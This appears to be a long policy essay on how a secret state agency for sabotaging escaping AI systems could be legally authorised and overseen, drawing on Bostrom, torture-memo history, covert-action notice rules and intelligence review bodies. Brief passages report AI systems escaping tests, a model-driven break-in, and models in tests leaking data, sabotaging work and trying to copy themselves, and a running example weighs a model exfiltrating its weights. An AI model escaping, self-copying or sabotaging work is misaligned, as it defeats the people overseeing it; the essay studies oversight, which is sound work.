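*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom 2019) makes the main philosophical case for giving states strong powers to prevent catastrophes. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. The hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, the devastation of civilisation will at some point become extremely likely unless states become much better at policing and at cooperating with each other. Bostrom defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half lasting more than a decade.

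Bostrom's main example is a world in which anybody can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon whatever the punishment. In today's world that would be over 8,000 people, and the police would have to catch them before they acted.

One way to do this would be to make everyone wear a device with cameras and microphones, which AI would monitor for signs of an attack. Bostrom estimates that this would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output. Another would be to lock up anyone who seemed to have more than a 1% chance of trying to destroy a city. He expects that after a few cities had been destroyed, the public would strongly support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. The expected-value argument would support it too, since a 1% chance of losing a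 city of a million people is an expected loss of 10,000 lives.

Bostrom's argument for preventive policing supports an agency of this kind less than it seems to. The policing he describes is meant for individuals and small groups inside a state. He proposes global governance as the remedy for dangerous competition between states, which he says might include a race to superintelligence, and he warns that stronger domestic surveillance might make conflict between states worse. He says one dominant superpower could in theory impose a solution on everyone else, but several rival agencies sabotaging each other's laboratories would be closer to the anarchy he wants to end. His argument also favours suppressing only what nearly everyone strongly disapproves of. That might cover deliberately releasing a dangerous AI, but hardly training a powerful one, which companies do openly and legally.

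Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true and whether more surveillance would be good on balance. He accepts that surveillance could help despots stay in power, and that even an unused system would create a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism". To reduce that risk, he suggests designing the system so that it works only with the permission of several independent parties. An agency that could act on its director's word alone would lack that protection.

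The economist Robin Hanson is more sceptical. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he worries that "bad cases make bad law", meaning that people reason badly about policy when they focus on unlikely but extreme scenarios. He also says that nobody has shown him data in which small groups become able to do more damage over time. A defender of Bostrom could answer that the hypothesis doesn't need a steady trend, because a single black ball would be enough. But then almost no evidence could count against the hypothesis in advance, and a government could use it to justify nearly anything. The escapes of July 2026 are evidence that AI systems can break out of a test, but much weaker evidence that one could kill millions of people.

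### Ten agencies and one mistake

Even well-meaning agencies would attack too often if each could act alone, because the most easily alarmed one would decide for all of them. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) proves this for people who all want what is best for everyone but judge separately whether to do something that affects them all. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) compares this with the winner's curse at auctions, where the winner may well have overestimated the item's value.

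Suppose ten countries have agencies like this one, and a harmless AI system looks suspicious. Each agency has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding that an attack is justified. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten hold back is 0.95 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 60%. So the chance that at least one attacks is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%.

Each agency is right 95% of the time, but the harmless system has a two in five chance of being attacked.

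If the agencies all rely on the same report, they may all make the same mistake. In the extreme case, there is only a 5% chance that anyone attacks, but if one does, all ten do. The real chance of an attack would probably fall between 5% and 40%. When agencies share a source, their agreement also stops being evidence that they are right. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American claims about mobile germ-weapons laboratories relied heavily on a story that one Iraqi defector, known as Curveball, had made up and told to German intelligence. Agencies that shared intelligence on AI, or bought the same detection software, could make a similar mistake.

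Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg propose a "principle of conformity", which would discourage people from acting alone in such cases. A simple version would forbid an attack unless a second agency agreed. If the agencies made mistakes independently, this would cut the chance of a wrongful attack from 40% to about 9%. Requiring all ten to agree would make a wrongful attack even less likely, but could leave a real threat unopposed. If each agency had a 90% chance of recognising a real escape, the chance that all ten would recognise it is only 35%, but at least two almost certainly would.

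The forum post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that acting without society's consent is usually beneficial. That may be true of inventors or dissidents, whose critics can see their actions and respond. The argument is weaker for secret sabotage, because the other agencies may not know that anyone has acted.

### Changing what the law means

A government that wants to do something the law seems to forbid can ask its lawyers to read the law differently. In 2002 the CIA wanted to use harsh interrogation methods on Abu Zubaydah, a prisoner it believed knew about planned terrorist attacks. American law makes it a crime for officials to torture people abroad. On 1 August, Jay Bybee, who ran the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, signed a memo that gave this law a very narrow meaning. Bybee and John Yoo, the deputy who wrote most of the memo, argued that physical pain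 amounted to torture only if it was as intense as the pain of serious injury, "such as organ failure, impairment of bodily function, or even death". They also argued that the law could not restrict interrogations the president ordered as commander-in-chief, and that an interrogator might be able to plead necessity. In a second memo that day, Bybee approved ten methods, including waterboarding, which makes a prisoner feel that he is drowning.

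There is a reasonable case for giving legal advice like this in advance. Legislators can't foresee every emergency, and officers need to know before they act whether they would be committing a crime. A written opinion also gives later investigators something to examine. Gross calls this approach accommodation and says its strength is flexibility. The objection is that flexible law is easy to manipulate, especially when the lawyers work for the government that wants a particular answer and nobody outside can read their reasoning. Gross also warns that emergency measures tend to remain law after the emergency ends.

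Jack Goldsmith, a later head of the same Justice Department office, withdrew the first memo in June 2004, almost two years after Bybee signed it and only after someone had leaked it to the press. His successor replaced it that December with one that dropped the extreme definition. Defenders could say that the department corrected itself, but in 2005 the office approved waterboarding again under the new definition. Meanwhile, officers who had relied on the lawyers' advice had a strong defence against prosecution.

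An agency for stopping AI could rely on more plausible readings of the law than Bybee's. Its lawyers might only have to decide that destroying a model counts as "intelligence activity", which the main US hacking law exempts, or as a "traditional" military activity, which needs no presidential finding. A secret opinion adopting either reading might therefore go unchallenged for longer than Bybee's did. The government could publish its reading of the law without revealing any operation, which would at least allow legislators to object.

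### A licence to break the rules

In *Why Terrorism Works* (2002), Alan Dershowitz, then a law professor at Harvard, considered a prisoner who knows where a bomb is hidden and won't say. He said he was against torture but was sure that officials would use it in such a case whatever the law said. He therefore proposed requiring them to get a torture warrant first, meaning a judge's permission to torture a particular person. He thought this would make torture rarer and easier to trace to those responsible.

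Gross replies that making room for torture inside the law would contaminate the rest of it and send a harmful message. Officials who could get a warrant for one case would probably ask for one in less urgent cases. Judges might also find it hard to refuse when they are told that thousands of people are about to die. Between 1979 and 2012, the secret American court that approves surveillance of suspected foreign agents rejected only 11 of about 34,000 applications. That is partly because officials often correct or withdraw a weak application before the judges rule. Having to put the case in writing can therefore do some good even if the judge almost always agrees.

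The proposal works better for sabotage than for torture. The law forbids torture in all circumstances, but it already lets officials destroy property in many. For example, a Texas court let the FBI delete hackers' tools from private servers. A sabotage warrant would therefore not legitimise something the law always forbids. It would extend Britain's double lock from spying to destruction, and a judge could ask whether anyone had called the company and what the code might do to the company's other customers.

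But a judge who accepted the simple inequality would approve almost any attack, because no number of patients comes close to 8 billion people. The legislature would have to set limits that the judge could not waive, such as a ban on attacks whose effect on medical systems is unknown. An officer might eventually face a real catastrophe and be able to stop it only by breaking one of those limits.

### Breaking the law and answering for it

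The political philosopher Michael Walzer (1973), in *Political Action*, described a newly elected leader who learns that bombs are hidden in apartment buildings around the capital. A captured rebel may know where they are. The leader believes torture is wrong, but orders it to save the people in the buildings. In Walzer's view, this may be the right decision, but the leader has still done wrong. He has dirty hands, a phrase Walzer took from a play by Jean-Paul Sartre, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands*. Walzer thought a good leader would feel guilty and accept a punishment. He also saw a weakness in this view, because there is usually nobody to punish leaders who break moral rules for reasons of state.

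Walzer later wrote that a country may break even the rule against killing civilians in what he called a supreme emergency, when the danger is both imminent and exceptionally terrible. He thought Britain might have been justified in bombing German cities when it stood nearly alone against the Nazis, but not later in the war, when it had other ways to win. An agency that relied on this idea would have to stop breaking the law as soon as the emergency was over.

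Gross turned a similar idea into a legal model. In an extreme emergency, an official may break the law for the public good, but must openly admit it. The public then decides, usually through its representatives, whether to punish or excuse the official. Legislators can pass a law protecting the official from liability, prosecutors can decline to bring charges, juries can acquit and presidents can pardon. Gross expects that not knowing the outcome beforehand will discourage officials from breaking the law lightly.

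Gross's best example is George Little, an American naval captain who seized a Danish ship in 1799 on the president's instructions. The Supreme Court ruled in 1804 that the instructions went beyond what Congress had allowed, and that Little had to pay damages himself. Congress repaid him in 1807, but the seizure remained illegal, and the next captain could not treat it as a precedent. Gross considers this the main advantage of his model, because courts can enforce strict rules in ordinary cases without worrying that they have left the country defenceless in an emergency.

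Critics object that officials who get away with breaking the law once will do it again, and that a power outside the law has no legal limits. Gross answers that having to admit a crime and justify it in public is itself a limit. This is a fair answer for a naval captain who brings a captured ship into harbour. But nothing forces officials to admit what they did, and the agency would exist to carry out operations that its government denies. If the agency broke the law and kept quiet, it would have the freedom to act illegally that Gross's model allows, without the public judgement that is supposed to control that freedom.

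### The Israeli ruling

Israel's courts have tried to keep this kind of exception narrow. Until 1999, internal directives let officers of Shin Bet, the country's security service, use physical force in some interrogations. Officers shook suspects violently or kept them tied for hours to a low, tilted chair with a sack over their heads. One suspect died after an officer shook him. The government argued that the directives were legal because Israeli criminal law excuses an act immediately necessary to save someone from serious harm, if there is no other way to prevent the harm.

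In *Public Committee Against Torture v. Israel* (1999), nine judges of Israel's Supreme Court unanimously ruled that the necessity defence could not justify directives letting Shin Bet officers use force in interrogations. They were prepared to assume that an officer who used force to find a bomb could plead necessity at trial, even if the bomb was set to go off weeks later. But they held that the defence is meant for a person improvising in an unexpected situation, so a government can't use it to write rules for situations it expects. Parliament would have to grant officers that power. Judge Yaakov Kedmi agreed that the directives were illegal but wanted to suspend the judgment for a year, so that Shin Bet could still use exceptional methods in the rarest emergencies with the attorney general's approval.

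Individual excuses have been hard to keep from turning into a policy. Seven weeks after the ruling, the attorney general published the conditions under which he would consider not prosecuting interrogators. Shin Bet then wrote guidelines for interrogators on consulting senior officials when they thought a case of necessity had arisen. In *Tbeish v. Attorney General* (2018), the Supreme Court of Israel upheld a decision not to open a criminal investigation into the interrogation of Firas Tbeish, a Hamas member suspected of hiding weapons. He said interrogators had beaten him and forced him into painful positions. They denied most of this but admitted using "special means", which remain secret. The court accepted that he had not been tortured and that necessity covered what the interrogators did, although nobody knew when an attack might happen.

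The government said such cases were a tiny percentage of its terrorism interrogations, and consulting a superior may well prevent some abuses. But an officer who follows written guidelines and asks senior officials first is not really improvising. Parliament never voted for this practice, which looks a lot like the advance permission that the judges ruled out in 1999.

### Does a likely pardon deter anyone?

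An officer who expects a pardon has much less to fear. Suppose the penalty for an illegal attack is ten years in prison, the chance of discovery is one in five, and the chance of a pardon is nine in ten. The officer would then serve about ten weeks on average. In a secret agency, the chance of discovery might be even lower. Israel's president pardoned the head of Shin Bet and several other officers in 1986, before anyone had charged them, over the killing of two captured bus hijackers and the lies that followed. Gross admits that in the United States, the government almost always pays when courts hold officials personally liable for violating someone's constitutional rights.

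He replies that a pardon at home doesn't remove every consequence, since victims may still be able to claim compensation and foreign courts may prosecute. A spy who has committed sabotage abroad faces a real threat of foreign prosecution, though mostly while within reach of the foreign authorities.

The threat of prison would also do little to stop an officer who is convinced that everyone is about to die. It may do more to deter officers who aren't sure. If they know they will go to prison for a bad decision, they have a reason to check the evidence again before they attack. This works only if a pardon depends on how reasonable the decision was, which people can judge only after hearing the evidence. A president who promised pardons in advance would remove that incentive, and would in practice be allowing officers to break the law without a judge's approval.

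### The example operation

The officer is still in the server room at hour 30, looking at a maintenance schedule that lists a backup for that night. Suppose the law forbids any attack whose effect on hospitals is unknown.

Under the simple inequality, the officer should ignore the schedule. Suppose the schedule means the chance that the AI is escaping is 1% instead of 16%, one escape in a thousand would kill everyone, and the code has an even chance of stopping the escape. The attack would still save 40,000 lives on average, far more than the number of patients in the hospitals. With stakes this large, hardly anything the officer could find in the building would justify leaving. The result changes only if the officer also counts the chance that the attack itself sets off a disaster, which the officer cannot estimate from a server room.

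If the agency's lawyers had already decided in secret that deleted records don't count as harm to a hospital, the officer would believe the attack was legal. Nobody at headquarters would have had to defend that reading to an outsider, and the schedule would not change it.

A judge with the power to license sabotage could have read the plan in the first few hours. Under the ban on attacks with unknown effects, the judge would have had to refuse unless the engineers could first establish what the code would do to the records. If they did, the judge could still have made the warrant lapse at any sign of a scheduled backup. The officer would then have had to leave, without having to decide alone whether the world was in danger.

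Without a licence, the officer could break the law and plead necessity later. That plea would probably fail under the Israeli test, because the agency had prepared the code long before instead of improvising a response, and nobody had tried calling the company. An officer who had seen the schedule would also struggle to show that the danger was certain. If the AI really was escaping and the code stopped it, a jury might acquit or a president might grant a pardon, but the government would first have to admit that the officer had been in the building.

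## Who is told: clearances, compartments and notice to legislators

A legislator, lawyer or judge can object to an operation only after somebody has told them about it. The government that plans the operation makes most of the rules about who hears of it.

The American government sorts its secrets into three levels, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, according to how much damage their release would do. People with a clearance may read a secret at that level only if they need it for their work, a condition known as need to know. The government puts its most sensitive secrets in compartments, which admit only named people, whatever their clearance. Two officials with the same clearance may therefore be unable to discuss their work with each other. Most intelligence compartments are inside Top Secret, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlled Access Programs of the Intelligence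 Community* (2022). Some compartments are unacknowledged, which means that only the people admitted to them know they exist.

The military calls its version a special access programme. For the most sensitive kind, called "waived" programmes, the Pentagon can leave information out of its normal reports to Congress and give it only to a few senior legislators.

Compartments limit the damage one traitor can do. Robert Hanssen, an FBI official, spied for Moscow on and off for more than 20 years, and he could have betrayed far more if he had been able to read everything. But compartments also hide failures. The Federation of American Scientists (2013), which campaigns against excessive secrecy, cites the A-12, a naval aircraft the Pentagon abandoned after spending billions. In 1991 the House Armed Services Committee concluded that the special access system was harming the national security it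 was supposed to protect.

### Who gets in

The Department of Defense's *DoDI 5205.11* (2024) requires anyone entering a special access programme to be nominated by someone already inside it, sign a secrecy agreement and accept random lie-detector tests. The department's *Special Access Program Policy* (2024) limits entry to the smallest number of people necessary. Both staff and overseers can qualify, but a sceptic still needs an insider to nominate them and an official to approve.

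Members of Congress can see ordinary secrets without a background check because of their office. For special access programmes, they need approval from the deputy defence secretary or the head of the Pentagon's special access office. Members of the defence committees are entitled to see the programmes their committee oversees, except waived ones. Members of the intelligence committees can see only those the Pentagon has labelled as intelligence-related. A waived programme is open to each committee's chair, its senior member from the minority party, the staff directors and one security manager. Anyone else needs permission from the defence secretary or the deputy. A contractor who is worried about a programme can't give its material to Congress without the special access office's approval.

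An official who controls access to a secret programme also controls who can object to it. The CIA told the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee about its harsh interrogation methods in September 2002, after it had used them on Abu Zubaydah. According to the committee's study, the other members learned of them in September 2006, hours before President Bush announced the programme to the public. Until then, most of the senators overseeing the CIA couldn't object to the methods or vote to stop funding them.

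Congress has put some limits on this control. Under the U.S. Code, the Pentagon can't start a special access programme until it has notified the defence committees and waited 30 days. An intelligence agency must also notify Congress before it creates a compartment. Since 2021 the law has forbidden the defence secretary and the Director of National Intelligence to limit the defence committees' access to classified programmes in their jurisdiction. That seems to conflict with the provision for waived programmes, which Congress left in place.

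These rules would make it hard to set up the agency without any legislator knowing. But a legislator might know about the compartment for years without hearing about a particular attack.

### Notice of a covert action

The president must normally report a finding to both intelligence committees in writing, as soon as possible after approving it and before the operation starts. The committees have about 40 members in total. They can ask for documents, including the legal basis for the operation, so they could demand to see a secret legal opinion that stretched the law. However, the U.S. Code qualifies the duty to inform the committees with "due regard" for protecting sensitive sources and methods.

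Under one of two exceptions, a finding can go to the Gang of Eight instead of the full intelligence committees if the president decides that "extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests of the United States" make it essential to limit access. The Gang of Eight consists of the chairs and senior minority members of the two committees, the Speaker and minority leader of the House, and the majority and minority leaders of the Senate. The president can add other congressional leaders. The remaining committee members must get a general description of the finding and be told that the eight have seen it.

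After 180 days, the president must either show the finding to all the committee members or give the eight a written statement that it is essential to keep restricting access. The law lets the president renew the restriction every 180 days indefinitely.

The president can also act without telling anyone in Congress beforehand, but must then "fully inform" the intelligence committees "in a timely fashion" and explain the delay. This late notice goes to the full committees instead of the eight, but the law doesn't say how late it can be. DeVine (2022), in *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community*, describes two cases in which presidents told Congress nothing in advance. Jimmy Carter didn't disclose the 1980 attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran until it was over, when the CIA's director briefed the committees. Most members accepted the reason for the delay.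 Ronald Reagan's government concealed its arms sales to Iran for much longer, and Congress learned of them from press reports in November 1986. The next month, Justice Department lawyers argued that "timely" gave the president "virtually unfettered discretion" over when to tell Congress.

A general finding signed months earlier wouldn't remove the duty to notify legislators. The president must report significant new steps under a finding in the same way as the finding itself, and the attack would probably count as one because of the risk to patients.

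The rules are looser if the military carries out the attack. The defence secretary must notify the defence committees within 48 hours after using a cyber weapon or carrying out certain sensitive cyber operations against another country, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2023). Other secret cyber operations may appear only in a quarterly briefing. The intelligence committees, which know most about covert sabotage, might not hear about the operation.

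### What the eight can do

The Gang of Eight can question the president, object and ask their party leaders for support. They can't veto the operation, but a president might hesitate to go ahead if all eight opposed it, because they could blame the president if it failed.

The eight also have some influence over funding. The CIA usually starts a covert action with money from a reserve fund, which Congress refills each year. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications*, the eight could persuade the committees not to refill it, though they would first have to tell the other members about the operation. That might stop a sabotage campaign lasting several years, but it couldn't stop an attack that starts and finishes in 36 hours.

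Critics say the eight legislators can't take notes, consult their lawyers or discuss the briefing with committee colleagues. Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, faced this problem in July 2003, after a restricted briefing on the NSA's surveillance of Americans' international communications. He told Vice President Dick Cheney in a handwritten letter that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and couldn't evaluate the programme without help. He kept a sealed copy. The programme continued, and the public learned of it from the *New York Times* more than two years later.

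The limited briefing may have been inappropriate. In 2009 Dennis Blair, then awaiting confirmation as Director of National Intelligence, told the Senate that neither this programme nor the CIA's detention programme was a covert action, so the Gang of Eight procedure should not have applied to either, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2009).

A legislator who revealed an operation in a speech to Congress would probably be safe from prosecution, because the Constitution protects what members say there. But the other members could expel the legislator, and the speech might put the officer involved in danger.

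The senators who sponsored the exception in 1980 intended the eight to decide when to tell the full committees. The committees apparently never wrote rules for this, and in practice the White House has kept control of that decision. In 2009 the House Intelligence Committee tried to let the committees decide how to restrict briefings. The Obama administration threatened a veto, and Congress settled for smaller changes, including the 180-day rule.

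### The case for telling few people

Presidents defend restricted notice mainly by pointing to leaks. Suppose everyone who knows a secret has a 1% chance of revealing it, independently of the others. If *n* people know, the chance of a leak is

1 − 0.99ⁿ.

That is about 8% for eight legislators and 33% for 40. But legislators are rarely the only people who know about an operation. If 200 officials already know, the chance of a leak is 87%, and telling 40 legislators raises it to only 91%. These figures are invented, and a legislator may be more or less likely to talk than an official. Still, they suggest that restricting notice to Congress makes most sense when very few officials know about the operation. In 1991 the negotiators who revised the law said they expected presidents to restrict knowledge inside the government just as tightly.

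Allies may also insist on secrecy. In January 1980 Canada helped smuggle six American diplomats out of Iran, reportedly on the condition that the CIA not tell Congress first. A foreign intelligence service with a source inside an AI company might ask for the same. The risk of losing such help is probably the best argument for notifying Congress late.

Speed is a weaker argument. Somebody can phone eight people in an hour, and the president doesn't need to wait for their approval.

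### Proposals to tell more people

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) proposes changing several of these rules. Congress could replace "in a timely fashion" with a fixed deadline and end the option of renewing restricted notice after 180 days. It could also require notice to the armed services and foreign affairs committees when a covert action might amount to a use of force. The Pentagon could stop giving waived status to programmes for weapons derived from AI, or Congress could forbid it.

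Patell and Guest address a different problem from an escaped AI. They want to reassure countries such as China that the United States would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, so that those countries don't attack first. If more legislators knew about a planned attack, a president who had promised restraint would find it harder to break that promise. Patell and Guest doubt that any one of their proposed measures would be enough, and warn that new rules for AI weapons might make rivals think such weapons were close.

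The same changes would help in governing the agency. Without the 180-day renewal, about 40 legislators would know about every covert action within six months. But a short attack might end before a fixed deadline, and none of the changes would let Congress veto an attack. The ban on waived status might not cover the agency's attacks, because people can write code that destroys an AI without using AI. A rule meant for the agency would have to cover attacks on AI systems as well as weapons made with them.

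### The British committee

Britain has no equivalent of the Gang of Eight. Prime ministers sometimes brief the leader of the opposition in confidence, but no law requires them to tell Parliament before a secret operation. The Intelligence and Security Committee, which has nine members from both Houses of Parliament, oversees the intelligence agencies. The prime minister nominates candidates after consulting the leader of the opposition, Parliament appoints them, and they elect their own chair. They routinely see highly secret material and can go to prison for revealing it.

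The Intelligence and Security Committee sets its own agenda and oversees seven organisations, including MI5, MI6 and GCHQ, according to its *Annual Report 2023–2025* (2025). All nine members can work together on the same evidence, which the Gang of Eight can't. But the committee can normally examine an operation only once it is over, and only if the prime minister agrees it is of significant national interest, though the government can volunteer information about one still under way.

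A new agency might fall outside the remit of the Intelligence and Security Committee. The committee oversees the three main services and other parts of government listed in an agreement with the prime minister. In July 2025 it complained that this remit did not match ministers' promise that it would oversee "substantively all" central government intelligence and security work (Intelligence and Security Committee, 2025). If the government put the agency inside GCHQ, the committee would already cover it.

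The prime minister can also make the Intelligence and Security Committee remove anything from a report that would harm the services' work. By convention, the committee asks the prime minister to respond within ten days. It did so when it sent its report on Iran on 27 March 2025 (Intelligence and Security Committee, 2025), and it published that report in July. An earlier report, on Russian interference in British politics, came out only after the December 2019 election. According to the Institute for Government, the delay was apparently over the report's conclusions rather than its secrets.

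Some reports are never published. In January 2026 the committee gave the prime minister a secret report on cloud computing, which is relevant to any attack on a data centre. Starmer (2026) told Parliament, in *Intelligence and Security Committee*, that the government had sent a secret reply in March. The public can't tell whether the committee criticised anything. According to the Intelligence and Security Committee (2026), the government accepted in February 2026 that the committee alone would decide whether to publish material that Parliament had referred to it, which is an exception to the prime minister's power.

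The committee's staffing has also caused trouble. In *Cabinet Office*, Julian Lewis (2026), a former chair of the committee, quotes the committee's complaint of "continued interference" by the Cabinet Office, one of the departments it oversees. In April the government said it had agreed to the committee's request for a bigger budget, but more money from the Cabinet Office doesn't make the staff independent of it. *Watching the watchers* (Tyrie, 2026) proposes changing the law on the committee's remit, funding and publications.

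### Finding someone who understands the evidence

Legislators who do get a briefing still have to judge the evidence. In the example operation, they would need to know whether a transfer about the size of a model's weights looks more like a backup or an escape. Many of the people who could tell them work for AI companies. After the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's staff identified the models responsible, which outsiders had not managed to do.

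Getting a Top Secret clearance for an outside expert usually takes months, so the agency would have to choose its experts long before an emergency. It would probably choose people who shared its view of the danger, and any who worked as Pentagon contractors couldn't take programme material to Congress without permission. Legislators would therefore need experts of their own. At present, each party on a defence or intelligence committee can normally have only one professional staff member with access to all the non-waived special access programmes the committee oversees, and that person may know nothing about AI.

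Experts from companies also have their own interests. Someone from the target's company might play down the danger, while someone from a rival might gain from an attack. Nobody else in the room could tell whether either was right. In June 2025 the US Army made four technology executives part-time lieutenant colonels to advise it, including Andrew Bosworth of Meta and Kevin Weil, then at OpenAI. American law forbids officials, including part-time advisers, from working on matters that affect their own finances, but the government can grant waivers when it badly needs someone's help, and it will often be able to argue that it does with AI.

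JASON, a group made up mostly of academics with clearances, is another model. It has advised the American government on secret technical questions since 1960 and chooses its own members. Academics can also have shares in AI companies or research grants from them, but they can declare these beforehand. A similar group for AI would be a better check on the agency if it could brief legislators without the agency's permission.

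Some of the insiders may soon be AI models. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, point out that the Pentagon now runs AI models on classified networks, while most rules against insider threats were written for people. In tests, models have leaked information, sabotaged work and tried to copy themselves. Pistillo and colleagues recommend testing each model in the setting where it will work and monitoring it continuously, much as the government vets its staff, though they accept that models may behave differently in real use. An AI assistant that could read several compartments would be a particular risk, because it could reveal secrets that no single officer knows. The agency might also be relying on a product of the company under suspicion if it used a model to analyse an escape.

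### Taking clearances away

Governments have to be able to remove a spy's clearance quickly, but they can use the same power to get rid of a critic. In 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission took away the clearance of J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs and later opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. The commission cited defects in his character and his associations with communists. In 2022 the energy secretary cancelled the decision because the process behind it had been flawed.

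In April 2025 Donald Trump revoked the clearance of Chris Krebs, a former head of the government's cybersecurity agency who had rejected Trump's claims of fraud in the 2020 election. Trump accused Krebs of censorship and bad faith. He also suspended the clearances of people at SentinelOne, the security company where Krebs worked, and Krebs resigned within days. An AI company could face the same threat if an employee criticised a secret AI agency, and it might lose government contracts if its staff couldn't do secret work.

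In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, revoked the clearances of 37 current and former officials, accusing them of politicising or leaking intelligence. One was Vinh Nguyen, a senior NSA data scientist who specialised in AI. Whatever the reason for including him, the NSA lost an expert who might have told it whether an alarm about AI was real.

None of these people is known to have lost access for opposing a covert operation. A critic inside the agency would be easier to silence than they were, because the public might not know that the critic or the compartment existed. American courts rarely question a decision to revoke a clearance, although in December 2025 a judge temporarily blocked the revocation of the clearance held by Mark Zaid, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers.

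### The example operation

The people inside the government who knew about the attack beforehand would include the agency's director, its lawyers, the analysts who saw the transfers, the engineers who wrote the code, the officer and the officer's supervisors. The president or minister would also know, unless someone lower down approved the attack. Whether any legislator knew would depend on which rules the government uses.

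| How the government runs the operation | Legislators who know before the attack | Legislators who should learn later |
|---|---|---|
| American covert action, normal notice | Both intelligence committees, about 40 people | None necessarily |
| American covert action, restricted notice | The Gang of Eight | The other committee members, after 180 days unless the president renews the restriction |
| American covert action, late notice | None | Both intelligence committees, "in a timely fashion" |
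| Attack by Cyber Command | Probably none | The defence committees, probably within 48 hours |
| British section 7 authorisation | Probably none | Perhaps the Intelligence and Security Committee, if the prime minister agrees |

In Britain, a judge might know about the hacking that revealed the transfers but not about the sabotage. Neither country's rules require anyone to tell the company, the hospitals or the government that hosts the data centre.

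With only 36 hours to act, an American president would probably notify only the Gang of Eight or give notice late. If the eight hear about the operation at hour 20, they will get the agency's own estimate of the danger and can't ask an outside engineer whether the transfers look like a backup. They could still ask whether anyone has phoned the company. But the president could answer that a call would reveal the agency's access, and the eight would have no power to require one before the operation went ahead.

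## How wrongdoing inside a secret agency is discovered

Legislators briefed before an operation get most of their information from its planners. Finding out what happened usually requires someone who can read the agency's files and question its staff afterwards. Several democracies have permanent bodies that do this. Their value depends on who appoints and can dismiss their members, what they may see, whether they act before or after an operation, and whether their decisions are binding.

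### Inspectors general and review bodies

The CIA has had an inspector general since the 1950s, originally chosen by the agency's own director. In 1967 the inspector general wrote a long report on the CIA's plots to kill Fidel Castro, and the report stayed inside the agency. In 1989, after the Iran-Contra affair, Congress made the post more independent. The president now appoints the inspector general with the Senate's approval, and the CIA's director can block an investigation only to protect vital national security interests. The director must then explain the decision to the intelligence committees within seven days.

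| Body | Appointment and dismissal | What it may see | When it acts | Do its decisions bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIA inspector general | President appoints with the Senate's approval, and can dismiss after giving Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons | CIA files and staff, unless the director blocks the investigation | Mostly after | No |
| Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner | Prime minister appoints a senior judge for three years; dismissal normally takes a vote of both Houses | All relevant files | Before, for hacking to get information; after, for sabotage | Yes on warrants, no on inspections |
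| Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency | Government appoints after consulting party leaders, and can dismiss only for cause | Everything except cabinet secrets | After | No |
| Australia's Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security | Government appoints after consulting the leader of the opposition; dismissal mainly for misbehaviour or incapacity | Everything, with power to compel sworn evidence | During and after | No |
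| Dutch approval board (TIB) | Government appoints people whom parliament nominates; dismissal only on grounds set by law | The minister's permission and the reasons for it | Before | Yes |
| Dutch review committee (CTIVD) | As for the TIB | The services' files, directly | During and after | Yes on complaints and some cyber operations |

Canada also has an Intelligence Commissioner, a retired judge who must approve some of the hacking that its signals intelligence agency does to gather information. The commissioner has no say over what Canadian law calls active cyber operations, which include sabotage abroad and need the agreement of two ministers. Britain has much the same gap, because a judge there reviews spying but not destruction. Unlike section 7 of Britain's Intelligence Services Act, Canadian law forbids the agency to cause death or injury in these operations, either intentionally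 or through criminal negligence.

The Netherlands has separate bodies for approval and review. The TIB has three members, at least two of them experienced judges, and rules on whether a minister's permission to hack or tap somebody is lawful. If it rules against the minister, the permission lapses. The CTIVD then inspects what the intelligence services did. The argument for separating them is that people who approved an operation may not want to find out that it was a mistake. In Britain, one commissioner heads both the judges who approve warrants and the inspectors who visit later.

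Dutch spies complained that advance approval was too slow against hackers who kept changing servers. Since July 2024, a temporary law has moved some checks on operations against hostile states' hackers from before the operation to during it. The CTIVD can order the services to stop, and the minister can appeal to the country's highest administrative court. This may be the best existing model for an agency with 36 hours to act, because the check can end an operation without delaying its start. But the Dutch rules mainly cover intelligence gathering, so a government might argue that they don't apply to destroying an AI model.

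### The American checks in late 2026

On 24 January 2025, four days after taking office, Donald Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general, including the Pentagon's. The dismissal emails gave "changing priorities" as the reason. *Undoing Accountability* (Pasternak, 2026), a report for the campaign group Public Citizen, counts 21 dismissals by March 2026. Barack Obama and Joe Biden had each removed one inspector general, though Trump called the first dismissals standard practice.

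Eight of the 17 dismissed inspectors general sued. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes found it "obvious" that Trump had broken the law by giving Congress neither notice nor reasons. She still refused to reinstate them, because they had not shown that they would suffer irreparable harm without their jobs. The next month Trump dismissed another inspector general, again without proper notice or reasons. The 30-day rule is meant to give Congress time to object, but so far a president has been able to ignore it with few consequences.

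The two inspector general posts that matter most for covert action have Senate-confirmed occupants. Christopher Fox became inspector general for the whole intelligence community in October 2025. According to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's page *Inspector General*, his previous job was advising the director, whose office he now investigates. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Executive Business Meeting* (2025) records that several Democrats supported him in a 13–4 vote. The committee backed Peter Thomson for the CIA post by 14–3, but the full Senate confirmed him only by 51–47, as Legal Newsline reported.

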